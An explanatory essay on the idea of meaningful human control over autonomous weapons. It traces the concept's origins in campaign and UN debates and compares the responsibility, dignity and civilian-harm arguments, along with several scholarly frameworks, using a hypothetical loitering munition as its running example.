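# Meaningful human control over weapons, and how military practice sets its content

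## What is meaningful human control, and where did the idea come from?

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people, and not only machines, decide on the use of force, and that their part in the decision is more than a formality. Broadly, they must know enough about the weapon and the situation, act in time, and be able to change what happens. How much of each is needed is disputed. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, still found no universally accepted definition twelve years after the phrase first appeared.

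The British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 while examining its own government's policy on autonomous weapons, and diplomats took it up at the United Nations a year later. In September 2026, a UN expert group adopted a report affirming that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, according to Human Rights Watch in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

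### Autonomous weapons, drones and advisory software

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense used nearly these words in a 2012 directive. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works to uphold the laws of war, describes autonomy in terms of a weapon's "critical functions". Its *Autonomous weapon systems* lists these as acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. The essential functions are selecting a target and applying force to it. A weapon that only takes off, navigates and lands by itself is not autonomous in this sense.

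The British Ministry of Defence used a much stricter definition in its doctrine, which required an autonomous system to understand "higher level intent and direction". In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) object that no existing or foreseeable weapon meets this test, so adopting it would postpone the whole discussion indefinitely. The American definition is so broad that it covers Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, South Korea's robotic sentries on the border with the North, and arguably even the landmine. States have not challenged Iron Dome's autonomy in international forums. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore use the American definition to identify weapons worth examining, leaving open which of them are acceptable.

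People often confuse autonomous weapons with remotely piloted drones. These drones have no one aboard, but a crew on the ground chooses the target and releases the weapon. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) reproduces a statement the British government made to Parliament in 2012, that its armed Reaper drone was "not an autonomous system" because all use of its weapons depended on commands from the flight crew. British Reapers had by then released 293 Hellfire missiles and 52 laser-guided bombs.

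A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions. It does not release weapons itself, and it formally leaves the decision to a person. But someone who approves a list quickly, with no means of checking it, may add little more than formal approval, so the question of control arises for these systems too.

### The steps of an attack

In a hypothetical case, a commander has reports that the enemy has moved truck-mounted air-defence radars into a stretch of countryside. Her staff prepare a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles over an area until it detects a target and then dives into it. They load the profile of that one type of radar vehicle, mark a box of ten kilometres by ten on the map, set a limit of two hours, and launch. If the munition's sensors register a match inside the box before the time runs out, it attacks without further command. Israel's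 Harpy NG is a real weapon of this type and, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini, can fly over an assigned area for up to nine hours in search of enemy radars.

An attack has roughly five steps: find, identify, decide, engage and assess. Finding means detecting that something is there, as when the munition's receiver picks up a radar signal. Identifying means determining what it is, which the munition does by comparing the signal with the stored profile. Deciding means judging whether this object may be struck now, given what is around it. Engaging means applying force, in this case through the dive. Assessing means determining afterwards what the strike hit. Because the munition has destroyed itself, people must do this by other means.

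A Reaper crew decides to strike while watching the target, whereas the munition dives when it detects a match, without a separate decision by anyone after launch. If a bus has stopped beside the radar truck since the launch, any judgement about civilians was made before the bus arrived.

UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, divides military control more finely. The stages run from collecting intelligence and analysing the context, through identifying targets and weighing likely civilian harm against military gain, to deciding to attack. UNIDIR asked whether human control is equally necessary at every stage and left the question open. The question matters because a person who controls only the final decision depends on the quality of the earlier stages.

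### In, on and out of the loop

The most familiar terms for human control over weapons come from engineering and refer to a "loop", the cycle of sensing and acting that ends in the use of force. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, gives the usual definitions. With a human in the loop, a weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both by itself, but an operator oversees it and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does both without any human input or interaction.

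The radar munition, as described, is out of the loop. If the staff add a video link and an abort button, it is on the loop, and if it cannot dive until an operator confirms, it is in the loop. Human Rights Watch, however, counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a human was nominally on the loop but the supervision was too limited to matter. It also cited a US Army lawyer, Jeffrey Thurnher, who favoured such weapons but held that oversight by a "rubber stamp" would not be effective.

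The image of the loop also draws attention to the last moments before the strike and hides decisions that people made earlier, in planning and programming. Someone chose the radar profile, the box and the time limit, and before that, engineers decided how close a match has to be. UNIDIR called the loop "somewhat ambiguous" and noted an argument that sound design and reliable functioning can provide sufficient control without a person approving each attack. In a House of Commons debate in June 2013, a British minister said that some defensive systems can run in automatic mode but that a person always sets the parameters (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013).

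This objection is right that the earlier decisions count, but it does not settle how much control is enough. Article 36 pointed out that nobody envisages a weapon for which no human sets any parameters. If setting parameters were sufficient, every conceivable weapon would meet the standard. Parameters can be tight or loose, and confining a munition to a ten-kilometre box for two hours constrains it far more than letting it operate across a whole front for a week.

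### The law, the treaty and the idea of a norm

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the laws of war, governs conduct in armed conflict, and its main treaties include the Geneva Conventions and their Additional Protocols. The rule of distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to verify the target, choose their weapons and methods with care, and call off the attack in certain circumstances. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. There is no formula for when civilian harm becomes excessive. Article 36 argued that deciding this takes moral judgement, and objected to treating it as a problem for software testing.

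A weapon review is a state's legal examination of a new weapon before anyone uses it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, from which the campaign group takes its name, requires the protocol's parties to conduct these reviews. Reviewers of the radar munition would have to ask how reliably it distinguishes the radar truck from other sources of a similar signal, and in what surroundings. In a background paper for UN delegates, Article 36 (2016) doubted that national reviews could be a sufficient answer to autonomy. If autonomous weapons lead armed forces to treat ever larger operations as a single attack, the tests that reviewers apply gradually become less effective.

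The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework treaty through which states prohibit or restrict weapons they consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement (Associated Press, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, carried by WFTV, 2026). The parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, first in informal meetings and later in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). They use the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS).

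A norm is a shared standard of proper conduct, whether or not it is also law. A fundamental norm is a general public standard of what is right or lawful, such as the protection of civilians. Armed forces also have procedural norms, which are standards for how things should be done inside an organisation. The scholars Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that procedural norms can form before any public debate.

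### How the phrase arose

In *Losing Humanity*, published on 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch called for a treaty to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. It wrote that these weapons did not yet exist, but cited predictions that they could arrive within 20 to 30 years. Two days later, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which Human Rights Watch's *US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems is First in the World* (2013) describes as the first policy any country had announced on such weapons. Without promising human control of every attack, the department required designs that allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

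*Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (Article 36, 2013) records that Article 36 published its paper on British policy on 23 April 2013, the day the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London. The paper was about a contradiction in that policy. A month earlier, Lord Astor, a defence minister, had assured the House of Lords that weapons would always operate under human control. Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a particular type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. The ministry wrote that letting the aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be "entirely legal" provided the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles.

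That hypothetical aircraft closely resembles the radar munition. The ministry expected distinction and proportionality to be particularly hard for a machine, and testing to be slow and expensive. But it thought a degree of autonomous operation was "probably achievable now" where targets were easy to tell apart and the surroundings were uncluttered.

The minister's promise and the doctrine note were consistent only if "human control" meant very little. Article 36 therefore asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". It set out three requirements. Operators and planners must have adequate information about the target area, the reasons a particular object was suggested as a target, the mission's aims and the likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable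 for the outcome.

UNIDIR traces talk of human control to sources including a 2010 statement by experts in Berlin, and credits Article 36 with adding the word "meaningful". Some writers name the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven as the originators, but the two published their account in 2018.

The first intergovernmental meeting on autonomous weapons took place under the CCW from 13 to 16 May 2014. *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* (2014), a report by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, presents meaningful human control as the main common ground there. UNIDIR gave a more reserved account, in which many states welcomed the concept as a useful basis for discussion while others wanted further study. It also noted that speakers were dropping the words "over individual attacks", so that some meant control over a weapon system and others meant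 control over its critical functions. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016), delegates referred to the concept throughout the 2016 meeting, but the United States preferred its own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment".

Some of this agreement was only about the wording. Amoroso and Tamburrini attribute the phrase's success partly to its "constructive ambiguity", which let states with different positions accept it. When critics called the phrase vague, Article 36 replied that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states spelled out what control requires. It preferred "meaningful" partly because the word suggests human meaning rather than an administrative or technical check.

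### Two premises and four elements

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for the 2016 meeting by the political scientist Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36, is the fullest early attempt to spell it out. It starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer gives the cue, without clear understanding, does not exercise substantive control. An example would be an operator who confirms the munition's dive because a light has turned green.

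The premises rule out two extremes and leave a wide middle. To structure it, Roff and Moyes propose four elements:

- The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The commander can expect the munition to respond to this radar and not to others, it fails safely, and its users understand how it works.
- The user should have accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context. Knowing the radar profile is not enough if nobody knows whether a village lies inside the box.
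- A person should act in time, and timely intervention should remain possible. A launch based on yesterday's reports may come too late to count as informed.
- Accountability should meet a certain standard, and should reach the organisations that build and maintain the system as well as the commander.

These elements apply before, during and after the use of force, which answers the complaint that the loop leaves out planning and programming. Article 36 also derives a rule of thumb from them. In surroundings of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer period of independent operation mean less control, because people and vehicles come and go and the commander's own aims may change. The degree of control can differ even for the same munition, for example between two hours over open country and nine hours over a town.

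How much human control is enough depends heavily on what counts as one attack. Roff and Moyes hold that a human must make a legal judgement about each attack at the tactical level, the lowest level of military command, so a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it. They concede that the law does not define the boundaries of an attack in practical terms and that one attack can involve several targets. One munition sent after one truck is easy to count as one attack, but fifty munitions released over a province for a day could count as one attack or as fifty. If they count as one, a single human decision would cover all of them. Roff and Moyes want a requirement of human control partly to rule out that interpretation.

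Any such standard also has to deal with the weapons that armed forces already have. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, whom UNIDIR cites, observed that many existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards proposed at the 2014 meeting. A critic can take this as a sign that the standards are too strict, while a campaigner can take it as a sign that armed forces have grown used to too little control. Roff and Moyes listed as a point for negotiation how far current practice, with its existing limits on control, should shape what people expect of future weapons.

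## Why should a human control the use of force?

How much human control is enough depends partly on the reason for wanting it. Writers on autonomous weapons have given three main moral reasons: someone must answer for deaths in war, killing by machine wrongs the victim, and human judgement protects civilians. A person can accept any one of these without the others, and each requires something different from the human who controls the weapon.

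### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument from responsibility is in the philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and it had not malfunctioned or confused its orders. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when the aircraft does it.

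He argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He also argues that nobody can fairly be held responsible for deaths caused by a weapon that is autonomous enough, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap. He concludes that using such a weapon is wrong.

Sparrow defends the first premise by appealing to respect. He writes that we treat enemies like vermin if nobody accepts responsibility for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. Responsibility also matters in practice, because courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify a culprit. He accepts that accidents happen in war, and condemns a weapon only if it typically leaves nobody responsible. He thinks anti-personnel mines also fail this test.

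To support the second premise, he considers each party who might be blamed. The programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and if it learns from experience, it may do things they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them then would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

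Sparrow thinks a commander can be held responsible for what a merely unpredictable weapon does, because she accepted the risk when she sent it out, just as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will land off target. He doesn't think this reasoning extends to a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because her orders then influence what it attacks without determining it.

The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that blaming something makes sense only if punishing it does, and that punishment requires an ability to suffer in a way that people would take seriously. A machine with that ability would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person at risk. He compares less advanced machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough that the adults who send them do not control them, but not mature enough to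 be held responsible for what they do.

The usual reply is that commanders are responsible for any weapon they release. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that we can use the military chain of command to determine who is responsible. The philosopher Susanne Burri, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, adds that a conscientious commander will use an autonomous weapon only where she can establish that the conditions for permissible killing are met, and that a commander who uses one anywhere else is to blame for the result.

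Amoroso and Tamburrini object that commanders often cannot know this. While a munition loiters for hours, the enemy may move a radar from an empty field to the edge of a school. The commander can then say that she could not have foreseen the strike, and the engineers, manufacturers and weapon reviewers can say much the same.

Burri's reply covers reckless releases, which may well be the most common case. It helps less when the release was reasonable but the weapon did something that would be a crime if a soldier had done it. If the weapon malfunctioned, this is an accident of the kind Sparrow accepts, but if it chose to act that way, someone was wrongfully killed and nobody is to blame. The responsibility argument therefore depends heavily on whether a machine can make real choices without being responsible for them. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the *Journal of Applied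 Philosophy*, holds that the argument rests on an incoherent presupposition and that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. Sparrow left open how autonomous these machines could truly be.

The radar munition probably doesn't create a responsibility gap. It compares signals with one stored profile, and Sparrow grouped the autonomous weapons of 2007 with other long-range weapons that may go astray. But a weaker version of his argument applies to ordinary weapons too. The harder it is to predict what a weapon will do, the fewer of its effects a commander can fairly be held responsible for.

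### Blame without control

An armed force could close the gap by declaring that the commander, or whoever sits at the screen, is responsible. Sparrow pointed out that the officer may then be punished for events outside her control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with limited control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technological system and the people behind it.

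One of Elish's main cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but other people had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had ignored persistent trouble with the filters that clogged that night.

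Elish's cases come from nuclear power, aviation and self-driving cars. They show how the nearest person can be blamed, but not how often this happens in armed forces. It could happen there if, for example, the radar munition had a video link and an abort button, and the operator had three seconds to notice the bus in a blurred picture. An inquiry would find that he could have pressed the button but did not, and might blame him.

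The same problem arises with decision-support systems. Sparrow described a fighter pilot whose computer labels the objects around him as friend or foe, and asked whether the pilot is still responsible if the labels are wrong. Under the argument from responsibility, the person who answers for the attack must have had enough knowledge and influence to deserve the blame, not just formal responsibility for it.

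### Dignity and the value of a life

The argument from dignity is about how people die, not who is held responsible afterwards. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions to an acceptable standard from the moral question of whether it should make them at all. Asaro, a philosopher of technology who helped found a campaign group for robot arms control, argues that it should not. He compares killing in war with a trial, where people have a right to have their case heard by someone who can question whether the rule fits. He argues that a machine should not replace that person, however well it performed.

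The argument is that taking a life is permissible only if someone has considered what that life is worth and judged that the circumstances justify ending it. A machine can process information about a person but cannot understand the value of a life, so killing by machine wrongs the victim even if a soldier would have killed the same person. Human Rights Watch makes the related complaint that algorithms reduce people to data points.

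Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, took a similar position in a 2013 report to the United Nations Human Rights Council. He held that a human being somewhere must decide to use lethal force and take moral responsibility for each life lost. This protects enemy fighters as well as civilians. He reasoned that if killing by machine is inherently wrong, nothing can justify it, even proof that it saves lives on average. An article on the ICRC's blog attributes to him the stronger phrase "affront to human dignity", which he used about law enforcement, where, unlike in war, the state has no general permission to kill members of an opposing group.

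An obvious reply is that shells and mines do not understand the value of a life either. Sparrow argued in *Robots and respect* (2016) that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy combatants. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) calls the distinction between these weapons and widely accepted ones illusory.

Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that people still make the decision when they fire a shell. A gunner aims it, and people have judged that the target warrants an attack before it leaves the barrel. An autonomous weapon completes the selection of a target after people have finished judging. The defenders can agree with the critic about mines, since Heyns cites the same concern as one of the reasons for the ban on landmines.

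If dignity requires someone to consider each person attacked, much accepted warfare violates it, because gunners who shell a trench know nothing about the individuals in it. A weaker requirement, that someone make a considered judgement about the attack as a whole, may be met by a commander who sends a munition after a known type of military vehicle in an area she has studied. Under this requirement, the difference between the shell and the munition becomes one of degree. A bus can drive into the path of a shell in the seconds before it lands, but far more can change during a munition's two-hour search.

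Another reply, from Burri, is that a robot following its algorithms shows its target no disrespect, just as a lion shows none to the prey it hunts. Amoroso and Tamburrini respond that deciding whether to kill or spare someone involves more than checking whether the target is legitimate. A soldier may be permitted to shoot an enemy and still decide not to. The lion is also a poor comparison because nobody sends it to hunt, whereas people choose to kill by machine, and any disrespect in doing so is theirs.

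*Crimes of dispassion* extends the argument to the people who carry out autonomous violence, claiming that it dehumanises them as well as their targets and that moral restraint erodes as killing becomes authorised and routine. Research could test the psychological part of this claim, but not the central claim that the victim suffers a wrong beyond the harm itself. Someone who thinks that only the harm matters to the dead will see no such wrong. *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2018) records that several critics have objected to relying on dignity here at all.

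### Would machines harm fewer civilians?

Evidence could refute the claim that human judgement protects civilians. Heyns defended it on the usual grounds that people can understand intentions and context, recognise that a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender, and act out of compassion. He expected these things to be difficult for machines. But such limits may shrink as technology improves, and he acknowledged that humans also misread situations.

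Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues instead in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It can have better sensors, combine information faster, and act without fear or anger. It need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin mentions this as a likely factor in 1988, when the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Robots working alongside soldiers could also report violations by the soldiers.

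Much of his evidence concerns how badly people behave. He draws on a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's Office about soldiers and marines deployed in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating non-combatants by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as those with low levels.

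These figures make it plausible that removing anger would prevent some abuse, but they do not show that a machine would do better overall. If most civilian deaths come from poor information, a weapon without emotions would do little to reduce them if it had the same information. Arkin's "ethical governor", a system meant to block actions that the laws of war prohibit, was a prototype that his laboratory had tested in simulation. He listed "daunting problems", including how to tell combatants from civilians.

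He also limits his claim in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, proposing such robots only for narrow situations and alongside human soldiers, with wars between states in mind rather than the counterinsurgencies of the time. He supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards. But he writes that there might be a moral duty to use robots if they did prove better at sparing civilians, and compares this argument with Human Rights Watch's case for using precision-guided weapons in cities.

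Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that decisions can be better on average without being better in every situation. Machines make different mistakes from people. Researchers have found image-recognition systems that mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors a human would easily notice. A person and a machine together might therefore do better than either alone, provided that the person catches the machine's errors, which experiments on operators would need to test. Other soldiers usually don't repeat one frightened soldier's mistake, but a software flaw can recur in every weapon that runs the software.

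Heyns objected that even if autonomous weapons reduced the deaths in each conflict, governments that no longer risked their own soldiers might use force more often, and total deaths could rise. Arkin's comparison between a robot and a soldier on the same battlefield cannot account for this effect.

To decide between the two sides, researchers would have to compare people alone, machines alone, and people and machines together on the same kinds of mission, with the same intelligence and rules for firing. The trials would need civilians who behave unpredictably, enemies who use decoys, and soldiers who try to surrender. Researchers would have to count military targets missed as well as civilians harmed, because a weapon could avoid harming civilians by never firing. Armed forces would then have to investigate real strikes to see whether the results held up. Testing Heyns's objection would require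 separate evidence on whether states with these weapons use force more often. Neither the survey of soldiers nor the simulation provides any of this evidence, so Arkin's claim and the claim that a human decision-maker always protects civilians better both remain hypotheses.

### Where the three arguments diverge

If the argument from responsibility is sound, an attack requires someone who could foresee and influence the result and who can be held answerable for it. The argument from dignity requires a person to consider the target. The argument from outcomes supports whichever arrangement harms the fewest people, which might include a human at every step or no human at all.

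The arguments from responsibility and dignity can conflict in the case of the radar munition. Suppose the commander knows how it works, has recent information about the box and sets a short time limit. She can fairly be held responsible for what it does, so the argument from responsibility may allow her to launch it without a video link. On a strict view of dignity, this is not enough, because nobody considers the crew of the radar truck or the passengers on the bus at the moment of the attack.

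Suppose the munition must wait for an operator to confirm the target. If he has a clear picture and time to think, his decision can satisfy the argument from dignity. But if the enemy jams the link, or the picture arrives late, requiring his confirmation could make a mistake more likely. If trials showed that the munition harms fewer civilians without him, the argument from outcomes would be a reason to remove him, even though the argument from dignity would still be a reason to keep him. And if he has too little time to judge, his confirmation satisfies neither the argument from dignity nor the argument from responsibility, even though he could be blamed for a mistake.

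Amoroso and Tamburrini want all three concerns met together. The human must be a "fail-safe actor" who prevents unlawful harm when the weapon goes wrong, an "accountability attractor" who can bear criminal responsibility, and a "moral agency enactor" who ensures that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. Anyone who rejects one of the three arguments has no reason to accept the role that goes with it. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not think these roles require the same level of control for every weapon, and they accept limited autonomy for systems that shoot down incoming missiles.

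People disagree about what "meaningful" requires partly because they have different reasons for wanting human control. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* observes that certain duty-based arguments support particularly restrictive readings of meaningful human control. Asaro makes one such argument, asking for an informed and considered human decision in "each and every use of force". A diplomat who cares mainly about responsibility could accept a well-informed decision at launch that covers everything the munition does for the next two hours, but one who shares Asaro's view would have to reject it.

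## What makes control meaningful?

Diplomats and armed forces need an account of what human control consists of, even while people disagree about why it matters. Roboticists, defence analysts, philosophers and lawyers have proposed several. One way to compare them is to ask what each implies about the radar munition.

Suppose the commander has trained with the weapon, engineers have tested it against this type of radar, and her reports on the area are three hours old. A public road crosses the ten-kilometre box. Nobody can contact the munition during its two-hour search.

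### Five levels of supervision

The roboticist Noel Sharkey ranks weapons by how a human and a machine share the work of selecting and attacking a target. Amoroso and Tamburrini use his scale with slight changes. It has five levels, starting with the most human control:

1. A person considers a particular target and starts the attack. The commander picks out one radar truck and sends the munition to it.
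2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them. The munition transmits three matches and an operator picks one.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it. The munition transmits one match and circles until the operator confirms.
4. Software selects a target and attacks unless a person vetoes it. In Sharkey's version, the time for a veto is limited, so the operator might have a few seconds to abort the dive.
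5. Software selects a target and attacks with no human involvement after launch.

The munition in this case is at level 5. Sharkey's scale is finer than the image of the loop, since levels 1, 2 and 3 all put a human in the loop. The difference between choosing and approving may matter in practice, because someone who picks one match out of three has to compare them, while someone who sees only one can just agree. Level 4 has the further problem of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, this tendency gets worse when a person can only override decisions that a machine has already made.

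The scale records who does what, but not how well they do it. An operator at level 3 who approves a blurred picture in two seconds ranks above a commander who spent a day studying an empty desert before a level 5 launch. A defender of the scale can reply that it is only a starting point and that each level also needs a standard of quality.

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which Asaro helped found, proposed a demanding standard in 2014. It requires a commander to be fully aware of the situation where the weapon will strike and able to respond to any changes since the attack was planned. Someone must think actively about the target and the likely side effects, and have enough time to do so. There must also be a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly. The radar munition fails this standard because the commander would not know that a bus had stopped beside the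 truck, and could not call off the dive if she did.

### An informed decision about a tested weapon

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) object that the kind of control ICRAC describes has rarely if ever existed in war. Commanders have lacked perfect, real-time knowledge of the target area since at least the catapult, and nobody can call back a stone after throwing it. They start instead from weapons that people already accept and ask what human control over those weapons has in common.

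Their examples vary widely. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide, and relies entirely on sensors and computers. A pilot who bombs a fixed target may have had no part in choosing it, because lawyers, staff and commanders did that beforehand. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that can shoot down incoming missiles or rockets without a person approving each shot. From such cases, Horowitz and Scharre derive three components of meaningful human control:

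- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
- Designers have tested the weapon and operators have trained on it, so that they can control its use effectively.

Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on does not have meaningful control. But no single person has to know everything, as long as each person is responsible for their own part. Control does not require an abort button either. Horowitz and Scharre count weapons that nobody can recall after launch as controlled if trained operators understand how the weapons will behave and what the weapons' limits are.

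The radar munition can therefore pass. The commander knows the weapon and deliberately decides to use it, but her three-hour-old reports may not be enough for her to judge that an attack anywhere in the box would be lawful. They may be enough if the road is nearly empty, but not if it carries refugees.

A critic can object that this method assumes what is in dispute. If a definition has to fit the weapons that armed forces already use without controversy, it can never show that people lack control over one of them. The ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018) also questions the starting point, asking whether a crew that operates a weapon directly has meaningful control of it, as people expect.

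Horowitz and Scharre answer that if a definition rules out nearly every weapon since the sling, it cannot identify what is new about autonomy. This is a good reply to ICRAC's demand for full awareness, but a weaker one to the more modest demand that a commander should know more when a weapon will search for longer. The word "sufficient" is compatible with that demand but does not specify how much more the commander should know.

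Another complaint is that the information requirement is redundant. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway*, from a research centre at the US Military Academy, says a similar requirement adds nothing to the law of war. Horowitz and Scharre can accept this, since they take no position on whether meaningful human control is a new rule or a way to make sure people follow the existing ones.

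### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) begins with the kind of control that makes a person morally responsible. It adapts a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who are compatibilists, meaning they think people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes. Fischer and Ravizza hold that a responsible person has "guidance control" over an action, which requires two things.

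First, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons. An agoraphobic man may know that he should go into the street to help someone, but his phobia stops him, so his decisions do not respond to a reason he recognises. Second, the process must be the person's own. She must see that her decisions affect the world and that others may fairly blame her for the effects. A brainwashed person fails this condition. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets it, and cannot blame the result on chance.

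Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people decide and act. For control to be meaningful, that process must respond to reasons and belong to someone, but neither condition requires a person to be nearby when the weapon fires. They therefore reject the view, which they attribute to Asaro and others, that control always needs a human decision shortly before each attack.

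They call their version of the first condition tracking. A system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. To make this more exact, they borrow from Robert Nozick, a philosopher who analysed knowledge by asking what a person would believe if the facts were different. For the munition, let P be the statement "this is an enemy radar truck and there are no civilians beside it". The weapon tracks P only if both of these are true:

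- If P were true, the weapon would treat the truck as a target.
- If P were false, the weapon would not treat it as a target.

The munition meets the first test but fails the second. When the bus stops beside the truck, P becomes false, but the radar signal stays the same and the munition still dives. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar failure in an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It gave good results only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

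The munition also does not respond when the commander's reasons change. If a ceasefire began an hour after launch, she would have a strong reason to stop the attack, but no way to do so.

However, the tracking test applies to the whole arrangement of people, procedures, machines and surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that people could keep control of driverless cars that cope badly with cyclists by giving the cars their own lanes. Similarly, the commander could restrict the munition to areas that civilian vehicles cannot enter. The weapon might then pass the test, although a ceasefire would still be a problem unless the search was very short.

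The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may hold that person responsible for its effects. The name comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but we can trace her responsibility back to when she chose to drink.

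The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the munition's engineers know that it sometimes mistakes a civilian radar for a military one, but assume that dealing with this is the commander's job. The commander accepts responsibility for the attack, but thinks the weapon distinguishes between targets better than it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that nobody in this case satisfies the tracing condition.

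Their account has the odd consequence, which they accept, that a commander who uses a weapon to gain an advantage, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war, has meaningful control of it. They say that both conditions are met because the weapon responds to her reasons, bad as they are, and she is clearly to blame. By the same reasoning, a commander would have meaningful control of the radar munition if she did not care about the bus, but not if she did.

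Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that control is necessary for good conduct but does not guarantee it. This answer is reasonable if control is meant to ensure that someone is responsible, but if it is meant to protect civilians, the account also needs a rule about which reasons a weapon must track. They say that people can disagree about which reasons are relevant and whose they should be, and that designers must settle this first for each use. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, also finds an ambiguity in current thinking about this kind of control and tries to resolve it so that designers can apply the idea.

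### Different control for different missions

Amoroso and Tamburrini think no single level of human control suits every weapon. The human always has the same three roles, as fail-safe, bearer of accountability and moral agent, but the level of supervision needed to fulfil them varies. They propose if-then "bridge rules" that connect these roles to particular weapons. The "if" part describes the mission, its location and how the weapon works, and the "then" part gives a level of control on Sharkey's scale.

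By default, a human must choose the target, which means level 1 or 2. States could agree on exceptions:

- A veto (level 4) might be enough for purely defensive systems that attack only objects, such as incoming shells.
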